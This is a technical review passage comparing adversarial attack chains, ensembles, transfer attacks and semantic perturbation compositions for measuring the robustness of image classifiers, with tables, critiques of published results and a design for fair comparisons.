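Mao and colleagues found their $\ell_\infty$ chain on an adversarially trained ResNet50 and ran it unchanged on six other CIFAR-10 defences. They also searched for a new chain on each defence. The table gives robust accuracy on the 10,000 test images.

| Defence | AutoAttack | Reused chain | Newly searched chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 51.28% | 51.19% | 51.10% |
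| AdvPT | 54.92% | 54.82% | 54.69% |
| MMA | 41.44% | 40.87% | 40.69% |
| JEM | 8.15% | 7.47% | 7.28% |
| PCL | 0.28% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Semi-Adv | 59.53% | 59.45% | 59.38% |

The reused chain lowered accuracy by 0.30 points more than AutoAttack on average, and a new search lowered it by another 0.11 points, or 11 images. On TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, the new search caused nine more misclassifications than the reused chain. Results were similar on three other network architectures and three other datasets, where a new search lowered accuracy by a further 0 to 0.17 points.

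The case with no gain was a DenseNet, where both chains left 49.90% because the new search had returned exactly the same policy, including the budgets and step counts. A search that tries about 420 of some 35 million possible chains would rarely find the same one twice by chance. But if both searches started from the same random seed, they would have tried many of the same candidates, and the match would be only weak evidence that this chain is the best one for both models.

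Mao and colleagues conclude that a search from scratch is unnecessary in such a case. The amount of computation a search takes supports this conclusion, since scoring 420 policies on 4,000 images each means attacking 1.68 million images, as many as in 168 runs over the full test set. An evaluator could instead use part of that computation to rerun the old chain from new random starting points or to add an attack to it.

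A new search makes more sense when the defence works differently from the one the old policy was found on. Mao and colleagues warn that policies are not guaranteed to transfer across defences, and Yao and colleagues gained the most from searching on unusual defences, such as those with a detector.

A change in the attacker's goal can also make an old policy useless. MultiTargeted, the main component of the reused chain, is built to produce any wrong label, so it cannot force a particular one. Mao and colleagues removed it from the pool and searched again for targeted attacks. The gains over PGD were small. On TRADES, for instance, the success rate was 7.54%, compared with 7.39% for PGD.

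### The 46.3% result

Liu and colleagues report a far larger benefit from building an ensemble for one specific defence. They ran their greedy algorithm on a model published by Rebuffi and colleagues in 2021, which led the CIFAR-10 leaderboard at the time and has 92.23% clean accuracy. The resulting ensemble reduced the model's robust accuracy to 46.3%, compared with 66.53% under their general ensemble, a difference of about 2,020 test images.

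This is hard to believe because the two ensembles are so similar. Both come from the same pool of five attacks. The general ensemble has four different attacks. Three are MultiTargeted and Auto-PGD with each of its two losses, so the fourth must be FAB or the margin-loss attack. The new ensemble has MultiTargeted, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, the margin-loss attack and FAB. If the model, images and budget were the same, the additional successes must come from whichever of FAB and the margin-loss attack the general ensemble lacked, or from different numbers of steps.

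Later evaluations of the same model found no such weakness. Xie and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 67.80% with FAB alone, 67.70% with Auto-PGD and the margin loss, and 69.40% with Auto-PGD and cross-entropy. Their ensemble of 17 attacks, which includes all three and a multi-targeted attack with the margin loss, still left 66.52%. In *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2024), Yamamura, Oe and colleagues used the margin loss with three optimisers and got between 67.45% and 67.71%. On two related models from Rebuffi and colleagues, *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) improved on AutoAttack by only 0.06 and 0.09 points.

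A valid attack that reduced the model to 46.3% would still give the best available bound, but an error is more likely because the later attacks are of the same kinds as the ones Liu and colleagues list. The evaluation may have used a larger budget, a different copy of the model or a small sample of images, or counted images outside the feasible set. The figure may also be a misprint for 66.3%, though that would still be 0.2 points below the result of the 17 attacks. The listed settings are also odd, because MultiTargeted runs for 128 steps although the search allowed only multiples of 63.

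Rerunning the four listed attacks and measuring how far each successful image is from its original would show whether the 46.3% result is correct. Until someone does this, 66.52% is the safer figure for this model, and the 46.3% result is not good evidence for building a new ensemble for each defence. Mao and colleagues' gain of about 0.1 points is a more realistic guide to the benefit of doing so.

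### Sending finished images to another model

To test whether altered images transfer between networks, Mao and colleagues trained ResNet50, VGG16 and Inception-v3 on attacked CIFAR-10 images. They then used one network to produce altered images and measured another network's accuracy on them.

| Substitute and target | Best single attack | Ensemble | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet to VGG | 64.75% | 63.93% | 63.85% |
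| ResNet to Inception | 67.34% | 66.05% | 66.21% |
| VGG to ResNet | 67.21% | 65.23% | 64.98% |
| VGG to Inception | 63.42% | 61.33% | 60.81% |
| Inception to ResNet | 65.29% | 64.98% | 64.38% |
| Inception to VGG | 59.82% | 58.54% | 58.32% |

The chain beat the ensemble in five of the six pairs, by 0.08 to 0.60 points. With VGG16 as the substitute, the drops are 2.2 and 2.6 points, measured against the best single attack, although Mao and colleagues emphasise a drop of 3%. The ensemble alone achieved about 2 points of each drop.

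Liu and colleagues found the opposite when they transferred images between three published defences. In all six pairs, the target model was more accurate on images from Mao and colleagues' method than on AutoAttack's, by 1.2 to 4.1 percentage points. For example, when the images were made against LBGAT and tested on Semi-Adv, Semi-Adv kept 80.23% accuracy on those from Mao and colleagues' method and 76.13% on AutoAttack's. Liu and colleagues' own ensemble transferred best in every pair, lowering accuracy by 1.1 to 1.6 points more than AutoAttack did.

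The two groups' results most likely disagree because they tested different chains. For their transfer experiment, Mao and colleagues changed the search to score each candidate by the *target's* accuracy. All six chains it found begin with FGSM at a small budget of 2/255 or 3/255 and continue with iterative attacks at the full budget, always including the momentum attack. None contains MultiTargeted. Liu and colleagues describe no such search, so they probably used chains that Mao and colleagues had optimised for attacks with gradient access.

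Such chains can fit the substitute too closely. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) compared over a hundred transfer attacks under common settings in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*. With a ResNet-50 as the substitute, one step of FGSM fooled the substitute on 49.2% of images and 12 other models on an average of 28.7%. Ten smaller steps fooled the substitute on 99.6% but the others on only 21.7%. Adding momentum raised the average on the others to 33.1%. These results are consistent with the choice of FGSM and momentum in Mao and colleagues' transfer chains.

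However, scoring candidates on the target requires querying it, 1.68 million times with the usual search settings. The experiment therefore applies to an attacker who can observe the target's outputs but not its gradients. An attacker with that many queries could also attack the target directly, for instance with Square Attack. A stricter test would search for the chain on some models and measure transfer to a model not used in the search.

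The two experiments also differ in their baselines and models. Mao and colleagues compared their chain with an ensemble from their own pool, while Liu and colleagues compared theirs with AutoAttack. If Mao and colleagues chose their ensemble for its strength on the substitute, only the chain benefited from feedback from the target. Their three networks have different architectures but share a training method, whereas the defences in Liu and colleagues' experiment use different training methods.

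The way an attack chooses which image to output can matter as much as the way it searches. If every attack in an ensemble fails on the substitute model, the ensemble can return either the original image or its best failed attempt, and only the failed attempt has much chance of fooling the target. An attacker could also submit every intermediate image from a chain and count a success if any of them works, but this gives the chain several attempts per original image. A fair comparison requires all methods to submit the same number of images and follow the same rule for what to return when every attack fails.

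### Searching over transformations to improve transfer

Another line of work searches for image transformations that keep an attack from overfitting to its substitute model. At each step, the attack transforms several copies of the current image, for example by rotating or rescaling them, and averages their gradients. It then adds the resulting noise to the untransformed image. Unlike in a composite semantic attack, the rotation or rescaling never appears in the final image, so the feasible set is still the usual $\ell_\infty$ ball.

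Yuan, Zhang and Shan (2021), in *Adaptive Image Transformations for Transfer-based Adversarial Attack*, train a neural network to pick a combination of transformations for each image. Their method, the Adaptive Image Transformation Learner (AITL), requires this training before the attack. Learning to Transform (L2T), by Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Transform Dynamically for Better Adversarial Transferability*, instead adjusts its choices during the attack. Its pool has ten categories of transformation with ten variants each, and every one of the 100 operations has a probability. Each of the ten attack steps works as follows:

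1. Draw ten sequences of two operations according to the current probabilities.
2. Apply each sequence to the current image and average the ten gradients.
3. Combine the average with the momentum from earlier steps, and move every pixel value by 1.6/255 in the direction of the sign.
4. Apply the ten sequences to the new image and compute the loss for each.
5. Raise the probabilities of operations from sequences with a high loss.

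A sequence $\varphi$ has probability $P(\varphi)$, the product of the probabilities of its two operations. For an operation $o$ with probability $p_o$, the update is

$$p_o\leftarrow p_o+\rho\sum_{l=1}^{10}L\big(\varphi_l(z),y\big)\,\frac{\partial P(\varphi_l)}{\partial p_o},\qquad \rho=0.01,$$

where $L(\varphi_l(z),y)$ is the substitute's loss on the transformed image. Suppose rotation has a probability of 0.2 and scaling 0.3, and the sequence of the two gives a loss of 4. The derivative for rotation is scaling's probability, 0.3, so rotation gains $0.01\times4\times0.3=0.012$. Scaling gains $0.01\times4\times0.2=0.008$. The probabilities then have to be rescaled to add up to 1, a step that the published algorithm leaves out.

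The whole attack takes 100 gradient evaluations, compared with ten for the momentum attack alone. Zhu and colleagues used a perturbation budget of 16/255, four times the usual ImageNet budget for attacks with gradient access. With a ResNet-18 as the substitute, using two operations per sequence instead of one raised the average success rate on nine other models from 80.9% to 89.0%, and using five added only another 2.3 points. Removing scaling from the pool lowered the success rate by 23.5 points, while removing translation or mixing with other images lowered it by 3.1.

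Zhu and colleagues also compared L2T with a random choice of transformations. Across nine substitutes, average success rates were 43% to 65% for random choice and 79% to 96% for L2T. This gap is surprisingly large given how little the probabilities can change. The attack draws 200 operations in total, so it draws each of the 100 about twice. If all start at 1% and the loss is 5, the formula raises an operation's probability by only 0.05 percentage points per draw.

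The number of copies may explain part of the gap. L2T's success rate rose from 75.7% with one transformed copy per step to 91.1% with 20, so a random baseline with fewer copies would be at a disadvantage. The right control would also use ten sequences of two operations, but draw the operations uniformly.

Wang and colleagues' comparison helps separate the effect of learning from that of diversity. They used 1,000 ImageNet images, a budget of 16/255 and ten steps to attack 12 targets, made up of seven undefended models and five defences. Their success rate counts every misclassified image, including those the model gets wrong without an attack.

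| Attack | How it transforms the image | Average success on the 12 targets |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum attack | no transformation | 33.1% |
| DEM | several resized copies | 65.5% |
| AITL | combination picked by a trained network | 66.0% |
| BSR | randomly shuffled and rotated blocks | 71.9% |
| L2T | probabilities updated during the attack | 74.5% |
| OPS | many sampled operations and perturbations | 90.4% |

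AITL did barely better than DEM, which learns nothing, and L2T beat BSR, which shuffles image blocks at random, by 2.6 points. Transforming the image at all mattered much more than learning which transformation to use. Robust targets also remained hard to fool. L2T succeeded 48.6% of the time against the adversarially trained model, but an attack without momentum or transformations already reached 39.7%, probably mostly from images that the model misclassifies even without an attack.

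OPS was by far the strongest, but it may also have used far more computation. *The Power of Decaying Steps* (2026) describes a variant that computes one gradient for each pair of sampled operation and perturbation, plus one for the current image. Ten of each would take 101 gradient evaluations per step, ten times as many as L2T. Wang and colleagues fixed the number of steps, not gradient evaluations, so the table does not show which method is strongest for a given amount of computation.

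Other work suggests choosing the pool more carefully. *AutoAugment Input Transformation for Highly Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2023) uses gradients to search for combinations that push the target model towards one chosen label. It restricts the pool to shearing, shifting, rotating and flipping because geometric operations worked much better in preliminary tests. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability through Block Stretch and Shrink* (2025) argues that most earlier methods take too little account of how the substitute model's first layers respond to the transformed copies.

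*Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026) uses a single family of transformations that imitates a change of camera position. The attack transferred better as the number of adjustable parameters rose from two, which allow only shifts, to eight, which allow a full change of perspective. More flexible warps, which bend straight lines, did not improve transfer further.

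## Testing whether a combination beats its strongest component

Most experiments so far have compared a searched combination with AutoAttack or another combination. Testing whether combining attacks helped at all requires comparing the combination with its own strongest component, using the same amount of computation for both. Published experiments cover only parts of this test.

### How to set up a fair test

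1. Use the same model, feasible set and test images for every contender.
2. Fix the number of gradient evaluations per image. A MultiTargeted step counts nine times, and gradient-free attacks need a separate count of queries.
3. Give the best component the whole allowance, once as a single long run and once as several restarts from new random points.
4. Run the combination's components as an ensemble, with the same settings but each from the original image.
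5. Draw random chains from the same pool at the same cost, as many as the search tried, and keep the best.
6. Choose the settings of every contender on search images and compare the contenders on separate test images.
7. For each pair of contenders, count the images that only one of them breaks.

The $\ell_\infty$ chain that Mao and colleagues found takes 800 gradient evaluations. For this budget, the main contenders could look like this:

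| Contender | Runs | Gradient evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Best component, one long run | MultiTargeted with 88 steps | 792 |
| Best component with a restart | MultiTargeted with 44 steps, twice | 792 |
| Ensemble of the same components | MultiTargeted with 50 and 25 steps, margin-loss attack with 125, all from the original | 800 |
| Chain | the same three attacks, each from the previous output | 800 |

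The ensemble and the chain differ only in their starting points, so any difference in accuracy comes from chaining. Comparing the searched chain with the random chains shows how much the search contributed. The same success rule should apply to every method. Mao and colleagues count a success if any intermediate output of their chain is misclassified, so a single attack should count as successful if any of its restarts causes a misclassification.

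Line 7 matters because two attacks can leave the same accuracy while breaking different images. In the earlier ten-image example, the chain and the ensemble both left 30% accuracy, but each broke an image that the other missed. The counts also help to judge whether a small lead is luck. Suppose the chain breaks $g$ images that the ensemble misses, and the ensemble breaks $l$ that the chain misses, so the chain leads by $g-l$ images. If the two attacks were equally strong, this lead would average zero, with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{g+l}$. A lead of 40 images is therefore more than two standard deviations if the attacks disagree on fewer than 400 images.

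### The searched chain and its components

Besides a chain, Mao and colleagues searched for the best single attack and the best ensemble in their pool. The table gives their results on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, along with those of other attacks they ran for comparison. The last column gives each difference in accuracy as a number of images out of 10,000.

| Attack | Gradient evaluations | Robust accuracy | Images that survive, compared with the chain |
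|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ten restarts | 1,000 | 51.95% | +277 |
| Auto-PGD, ten restarts | 1,000 | 51.27% | +209 |
| Best single attack in the pool | 900 | 50.12% | +94 |
| FAB | 1,350 | 49.81% | +63 |
| Ensemble | 800 | 49.58% | +40 |
| ODI-PGD, 20 restarts | 3,200 | 49.37% | +19 |
| AutoAttack | 4,850 | 49.25% | +7 |
| Chain | 800 | 49.18% | 0 |

The chain broke 94 more images than the best single attack, MultiTargeted, and used fewer gradient evaluations. The ensemble, which does no chaining, broke 54 more than MultiTargeted, so the remaining 40 are the best available estimate of what chaining added on this model. On the six other defences, the chain broke between 20 and 86 more images than the ensemble.

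But the ensemble and the chain did not use the same attacks. The ensemble combined MultiTargeted, PGD and the margin-loss attack, while the chain ran MultiTargeted twice and left out PGD. Mao and colleagues don't list the ensemble's step counts. If it ran each attack once and used the same step levels as the chain, its compute total of 800 means that MultiTargeted ran for either 50 or 75 steps, compared with 75 in the chain. In that case, the two put similar effort into their strongest attack, but the ensemble's use of PGD could still account for some of the 40 images.

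The chain's lead of seven images over AutoAttack is too small to establish that the chain is stronger. By the calculation above, the lead would be convincing only if AutoAttack broke at most one or two images that the chain missed. Repeated runs of AutoAttack can also differ by a few images. The reduction in computation is more impressive, since the chain needed about a sixth of AutoAttack's gradient evaluations.

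On stronger models, the chain's advantage in accuracy nearly disappears. On the 13 defences for which Liu and colleagues list both results, the separately searched chains left models with lower accuracy than AutoAttack did on seven, the same on four and slightly higher on two. The median improvement was 0.01 points, or one image.

The main control missing from Mao and colleagues' experiment is restarts. They gave PGD and Auto-PGD ten restarts each, but not MultiTargeted, their strongest component. Results from ODI-PGD, a version of PGD that picks its starting points to make the model's outputs more diverse, suggest that restarts can make a single attack much stronger. With 20 restarts, ODI-PGD beat the ensemble and came within 19 images of the chain, though it used four times the computation.

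A longer run of MultiTargeted would probably not have closed the gap. The search for a single attack allowed up to 200 steps, and its objective, read literally, favoured 100 extra steps if they broke even one more of the 4,000 search images. The search still returned a 100-step attack, so either it missed the longer run or the extra steps broke no more of those images.

Chaining attacks at random does not guarantee a strong result. The best of Mao and colleagues' 100 random chains broke 197 fewer images than MultiTargeted alone. A more informative control would keep the strong attacks and randomise only their order and starting points. Sun and colleagues came close to this control in a test with a fixed list of four attacks, where the full chain and the ensemble tied in accuracy.

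### Longer chains

Mao and colleagues' longer chains lowered accuracy more, and their extra steps looked like a possible reason. The policies show how many gradient evaluations each chain really took:

| Attacks in the chain | Policy | Gradient evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | MultiTargeted 100 | 900 |
| 2 | MultiTargeted 50, margin-loss 100 | 550 |
| 3 | MultiTargeted 50, MultiTargeted 25, margin-loss 125 | 800 |
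| 5 | MultiTargeted 50, MultiTargeted 25, margin-loss 100, PGD 25, FGSM | 801 |
| 7 | three MultiTargeted runs, two margin-loss runs and short PGD runs | about 1,100 |

The chain of three attacks beat the single attack with fewer gradient evaluations, so extra computation doesn't explain its advantage. The chain of two did so with even less computation, about 60% of the single attack's. This is good evidence that replacing some MultiTargeted steps with a margin-loss attack is worthwhile, but it isn't evidence for chaining, since an ensemble of the same two attacks might do equally well.

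The chain of five uses only one more gradient evaluation than the chain of three, so extra computation can't explain any difference between them. Luck in the search could explain a difference, because each length was searched separately. A fairer experiment would repeat the search several times at every length, with the same allowance of 800 gradient evaluations, and report the spread of results.

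The effect of chain length also depended on the threat model. It was smallest for $\ell_2$ attacks, where Mao and colleagues think adding attacks is just equivalent to running more steps, and largest without a norm limit, where chains of more than three attacks reduced accuracy to almost zero.

### The larger gap on ImageNet

On an adversarially trained ImageNet model at 4/255, the attack chain from CIFAR-10 reduced accuracy to 38.30%, compared with 40.03% for AutoAttack. On a second model, the chain reduced accuracy to 19.41% and AutoAttack to 21.54%. Mao and colleagues suggest that the larger images and greater number of classes make the attacks' outputs more diverse, so a good strategy can help more.

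The experiment used 1,000 test images, so a gap of 1.73 points is only about 17 images. It is unclear whether both attacks ran on the same images, because an accuracy of 40.03% is impossible in a single run on 1,000 images, where every result is a multiple of 0.1%. The figure could be an average over several runs, or it could come from a different set of images. If AutoAttack ran on a different sample of 1,000 images, the difference would have a standard deviation of about 2.2 points from chance alone, which is more than the reported gap. If both attacks ran on the same images, a lead of 17 would be convincing as long as there were no more than about 70 images on which one attack succeeded and the other failed.

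Even a real gap might not come from chaining. Mao and colleagues don't report ImageNet results for the best single attack or the ensemble. Liu and colleagues' ensemble, which doesn't chain attacks, also beat AutoAttack's published results on ImageNet.

### Fixed budgets and unseen models in 2026

Scionis and colleagues followed more of the rules for a fair test. They used a greedy algorithm to build ensembles on 17 models, with fixed budgets of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image, then tested the ensembles on 13 other models. They scored each ensemble by how close it came to the result of running the entire pool. The average scores on the two groups differed by less than 0.4 percentage points, so the ensembles did not overfit to the first 17 models.

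The results against AutoAttack depended on the norm. Under the usual $\ell_2$ budgets, the ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 unseen models, even with only 4,000 queries. On seven of them, all trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the 4,000-query ensemble reduced accuracy further than AutoAttack did and used fewer queries. On one CIFAR-10 model, for example, it reduced accuracy to 70.5%, while AutoAttack reduced it to 71.1% after 7,006 queries.

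Under $\ell_\infty$ limits, combining more runs did not produce a stronger attack than AutoAttack. With 12,000 queries, the ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack on only five of the 13 models and left the models with 0.2 points more accuracy on average. On one ImageNet model, the ensemble left 33.1% accuracy, while AutoAttack left 32.2% with about a quarter of the queries. This comparison disadvantages the ensembles, because Scionis and colleagues built them to perform well over a range of perturbation budgets, while AutoAttack is designed for one.

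When the $\ell_\infty$ allowance rose from 4,000 to 8,000 queries, the greedy algorithm added no new attack. It used 3,800 of the additional queries to restart two versions of Auto-PGD that it had already selected, and the other 200 to run a third attack for longer. At 12,000 queries it added another attack, but restarts still used 73% of the total. If a combination beats its best component run without restarts, the improvement may therefore come from the extra attempts rather than the variety of attacks.

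Scionis and colleagues don't compare their ensembles with the best single attack at the same cost, so their results can't rule this out.

### Semantic compositions and the no-overlap bound

For semantic perturbations, the published results allow a test that needs no list of individual images. Hsiung and colleagues attacked the $\ell_\infty$-trained CIFAR-10 ResNet50 with each of their five semantic operations alone. The success rates were 19.3% for hue, 2.6% for saturation, 9.3% for rotation, 11.7% for brightness and 8.4% for contrast. An ensemble of the five would break at least the 19.3% that hue breaks. It would break the most images if no two operations broke the same one, and its success rate would then be the sum:

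$$19.3+2.6+9.3+11.7+8.4=51.3\%.$$

The composition with a learned order succeeded on 75.5% of the initially correct images. It must therefore have broken at least 24.2% of them, about 2,100 out of 8,700, that had survived all five single attacks. The actual number is probably higher, because images close to a decision boundary tend to be vulnerable to several operations. The composition succeeded on 63.8% even with a random order, but on only 46.3% with all parameters tuned jointly, which an ensemble of the single attacks might have matched.

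The same calculation works for other models:

| Model | Sum of the five single success rates | Composition, random order | Composition, learned order |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 ResNet50, undefended | 28.7% | 37.4% | 53.6% |
| CIFAR-10 WideResNet34, trained on $\ell_\infty$ attacks | 70.2% | 80.4% | 90.5% |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet50, trained on composed perturbations | 14.9% | 15.0% | 18.8% |
| SVHN WideResNet34, trained on $\ell_\infty$ attacks | 38.2% | 47.6% | 61.6% |
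| ImageNet ResNet50, undefended | 66.8% | 59.1% | 72.9% |
| ImageNet ResNet50, trained on $\ell_\infty$ attacks | 91.9% | 77.6% | 85.6% |
| ImageNet ResNet50, trained on composed perturbations | 35.0% | 27.8% | 34.6% |

The learned order's success rate exceeded the sum of the single operations' rates on all 12 CIFAR-10 models and all four SVHN models, but on only one of four ImageNet models. The single operations are stronger on ImageNet. For the $\ell_\infty$-trained model, hue alone succeeded on 39.9% of images, and an ensemble of the single operations could succeed on anywhere from 39.9% to 91.9%. The composition's 85.6% falls within this range, so these totals don't show whether composing helped. Finding out would require counting the images on which at least one single operation succeeds.

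Mao and colleagues' experiment without a norm limit gives a more extreme result. Two defences for telling birds from bicycles kept nearly 100% accuracy under each of the 19 attacks in the pool, but applying fog twice and then SPSA reduced both to around zero. However, two layers of fog make a picture that no single attack in the pool is allowed to produce. Hsiung and colleagues' compositions also have a larger feasible set than any of their components.

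### Could restarts explain the difference?

The comparison with single operations did not use equal compute. One ten-step run of each operation takes 50 gradient evaluations in total, while the composition may make up to five passes and use about 255. If each single attack was run only once, a fair ensemble would run each of them five times.

The variation between repeated runs gives a rough idea of how much this would help. Suppose image $i$ breaks with probability $p_i$ in any one run of an attack. The expected number of images that fail to break in the first run but break in a second is

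$$\sum_i p_i(1-p_i).$$

If the images' outcomes are independent, this is also the variance of the number of broken images from run to run. On the $\ell_\infty$-trained ResNet50, the reported spread for brightness was 0.2 points, or about 17 images. Squaring 17 gives about 300 images, so a second run would add about 3.5 points. The spread for rotation was 0.1 points, so a second run would add about 0.9 points. For the other three operations, the spread rounds to zero.

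A second run of all five would thus raise the sum from 51.3% to about 56%. Each later run would add no more than the second, so four extra runs would bring the sum to at most 69%, still below 75.5%. This estimate is rough because the published spreads are rounded and squaring them magnifies the error. Restarts are unlikely to explain the whole difference on this model, but they could where the difference is small, as on the CIFAR-10 model trained on composed perturbations, where the learned order exceeded the sum by only 3.9 points.

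A direct check would be easy because each semantic operation has a single parameter. Testing 50 evenly spaced values for each operation takes 250 runs of the model per image and does not depend on gradients or the choice of starting point.

### Adding bounded noise

The bound is much less conclusive once the composition includes $\ell_\infty$ noise. On the same $\ell_\infty$-trained ResNet50, 20 steps of PGD with noise alone succeeded on 38.6% of the images. Adding this to the success rates of the semantic operations gives a bound of 89.9%, which is below the 95.8% that the six-operation composition reached in learned order but above the 87.6% it reached in random order. With AutoAttack as the noise attack, the success rate of noise alone rises to 43.4% and the bound to 94.7%. The learned order is then only 1.1 points above the bound, and a few restarts of the semantic operations could erase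 that margin.

Smaller compositions can give clearer evidence because their bounds are lower. Composing brightness, contrast and noise succeeded on 78.0% of this model's images, while their separate success rates add up to 63.5%, even with AutoAttack supplying the noise. The bound is also more useful on models that resist the semantic operations when each is applied alone. For the ResNet50 trained on composed perturbations, the success rates of the six individual attacks add up to 63.9% with AutoAttack, and the composition reached 73.5%.

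In other cases, a stronger attack that used only noise did better than the composition. AutoAttack broke more images than the composition of hue, saturation and noise on all four CIFAR-10 models trained on composed perturbations. On one of these models, the success rates were 49.0% for AutoAttack, 47.0% for the composition and 43.2% for 20 steps of PGD. Someone who compared the composition only with PGD would conclude that adding colour changes helped.

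The same happened on ImageNet. Against the model trained on composed perturbations, AutoAttack succeeded on 65.1% of images, more than any of the ten ordered pairs of noise and a semantic operation. Noise followed by rotation succeeded on 56.5%, less than the 57.9% for PGD with noise alone. This is probably because the noise had ten steps per pass in the pair and 20 when it ran alone, since early stopping kept the rotation from undoing any successes.

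AutoAttack uses far more computation than these compositions, so its better results don't come from an equal comparison either. An evaluator could correct for this by replacing the composition's ten-step noise attack with Auto-PGD and a targeted loss, then running that same attack alone with as much computation as the whole composition uses.

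## Telling a stronger attack from a larger threat model

Robust accuracy can fall because an attack searches the feasible set better, or because that set, the images the attacker is allowed to produce, is larger. A better search gives a tighter bound on robust accuracy under the same threat model, while a larger set changes the threat model. Attacks that combine colour changes, rotation and noise often improve the search and enlarge the set together. To separate the two effects, an evaluator first has to work out which images each attack can produce.

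### Union and composition

Let $S_k(x)=\{T_k(x;\delta):\delta\in E_k\}$ be the feasible set of one component, for instance all rotations of $x$ by up to 10 degrees. Running two components separately, as an ensemble does, covers their union. Applying them one after the other covers their composition:

$$S_\cup(x)=S_1(x)\cup S_2(x),\qquad S_\circ(x)=\{T_2(T_1(x;\delta_1);\delta_2):\delta_1\in E_1,\ \delta_2\in E_2\}.$$

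Suppose each component has a setting that changes nothing, such as a rotation of 0 degrees or a contrast factor of 1. With the second component on this setting, the composition produces every image in $S_1(x)$. With the first on it, the composition produces every image in $S_2(x)$. The composition therefore contains the union. If $R(S)$ is the true robust accuracy for the feasible set $S$, then

$$R(S_\circ)\le R(S_\cup)\le\min\{R(S_1),R(S_2)\}.$$

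Suppose the correct class leads by 5 points on an image. Changing the brightness can reduce the lead by at most 3 points and adding noise by at most 4, so neither alone can cause a misclassification, however good the optimiser is. If the effects add up, the two together reduce the lead by 7 points and the model fails. The combined attack succeeds only because the threat model now allows both changes at once.

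The composition is usually far larger than the union. With nine values for each of the five semantic operations, including "no change", single operations produce 41 different images, while composing the operations in one fixed order produces up to 59,049. An attack that also chooses the order can reach even more, because each order has its own set of images. Random and learned orders share this larger set, but a fixed order does not, so some of a learned order's advantage over a fixed one may come from the additional images.

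The containment fails if a component always changes the image. A chain that applies fog at a fixed strength and then noise never produces an image with noise alone, so even a perfect search over this chain could fail on images where noise alone would have succeeded.

A re-projected chain in a single norm, by contrast, keeps every output in the original feasible set. The true robust accuracy therefore stays the same, and a lower measured accuracy on the same images can only come from better search or luck. The $\ell_\infty$ chain that Mao and colleagues found is of this kind. Croce and colleagues also report a gain without a larger set. On one model, AutoAttack left 18.50% accuracy, and restarting Square Attack 30 times instead of running it once reduced this to 7.40%.

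The inequality also provides a check on the attack. If a composition leaves the model more accurate than one of its components does, its optimiser has missed images that the composition could have broken. This happened when AutoAttack, using noise alone, broke more images than a composition of hue, saturation and noise. An evaluator can correct for this by counting an image as broken if either attack succeeds.

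### How the budgets add up

Limits on the single steps do not always limit the total. The table ignores clipping to the valid pixel range.

| Steps | Limit on each step | Reach of both steps together | Intended limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise twice, without re-projection | ±8/255 | ±16/255 | ±8/255 |
| Noise, then contrast | ±8/255 and a factor of 0.7 to 1.3 | noise of ±10.4/255 | noise of ±8/255 |
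| Contrast, then noise | the same | noise of ±8/255 | noise of ±8/255 |
| Rotation twice | ±5 degrees | ±10 degrees | ±10 degrees |
| Brightness twice | ±0.1 | ±0.2 | ±0.2 |
| Saturation twice | a factor of 0.85 to 1.15 | 0.7225 to 1.3225 | 0.7 to 1.3 |

As an example for the contrast rows, a factor of 1.3 alone turns a red value of 150 into 195. If the attacker first adds eight levels of noise, the result is $158\times1.3=205.4$, so the noise has grown to 10.4 levels. If the noise comes last, the result is 203. Adding noise first therefore allows more noise whenever the factor exceeds 1. Contrast and noise still worked better on ImageNet with the noise last, so the optimiser evidently did not use the larger noise range.

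The rows for repeated operations concern the variable-length sequences of Sun and colleagues. For rotation and brightness, their halved intervals add up exactly to the original ones. If they halve the saturation interval around 1 in the same way, the product of the two factors ranges from 0.7225 to 1.3225, whereas the original limits are 0.7 and 1.3. Using the square roots of those limits would make the split exact, with each factor ranging from about 0.837 to 1.140.

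Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the split interval does not strictly hold for hue. The second shift of up to $\pi/2$ starts from an image whose hue has already changed, so the total can exceed $\pi/2$, though it stays within the original limit of $\pi$. They argue that the results still look more natural because the $\ell_2$ distance is smaller.

Clipping causes a different problem because it happens after every operation. If an attack raises the brightness by 0.1 and then lowers it by 0.1, a value of 0.5 returns to 0.5, but a value of 0.95 is clipped to 1 and then falls to 0.9. No single brightness change has this effect. So even with an exact split, repeating an operation can produce images that using it once cannot, although here they stay close to the original.

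### Sharing one budget between two attacks

A composition normally gives each component its full budget. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, studied a more restricted attacker who has to divide one budget between two types of change. They call this an affine attack. Its set of perturbations is

$$S_{\text{affine}}=\{\,r_1+r_2:\; r_1\in\beta S_1,\; r_2\in(1-\beta)S_2,\; 0\le\beta\le1\,\},$$

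where $S_1$ and $S_2$ now contain the changes rather than the changed images, and $\beta S_1$ is the first set with its budget scaled down to the fraction $\beta$. For rotation, the plus sign means that the attacker applies one change after the other. The attacker may pick a different $\beta$ for every image. If the full budgets are a rotation of 30 degrees and noise of 4/255, then $\beta=0.5$ allows 15 degrees and 2/255. Setting $\beta$ to 1 or 0 gives either attack at full strength, so the affine set contains the union. The full composition in turn contains the affine set.

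Tramèr and Boneh proved that mixing two kinds of norm-bounded noise gains nothing over the union when the classifier is linear. The change in a linear classifier's score is proportional to the size of the noise, so the effect of a mixture is a weighted average of the two attacks' effects at full strength, which never exceeds the larger of the two. In the example with a lead of 5 points, half of the brightness budget and half of the noise budget remove $1.5+2=3.5$ points, less than the 4 points from noise alone. The proof extends to models that are linear near each image.

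Rotations and shifts break this rule, because their effect need not grow with their size. Tramèr and Boneh showed this using a simplified input with one highly informative number and many weakly informative ones. A rotation or shift moves the informative number to one of $N$ positions. For their proof, they constructed an input for which the most harmful move is also the shortest, so the attacker uses only $2/N$ of the budget on it and can use the rest for noise.

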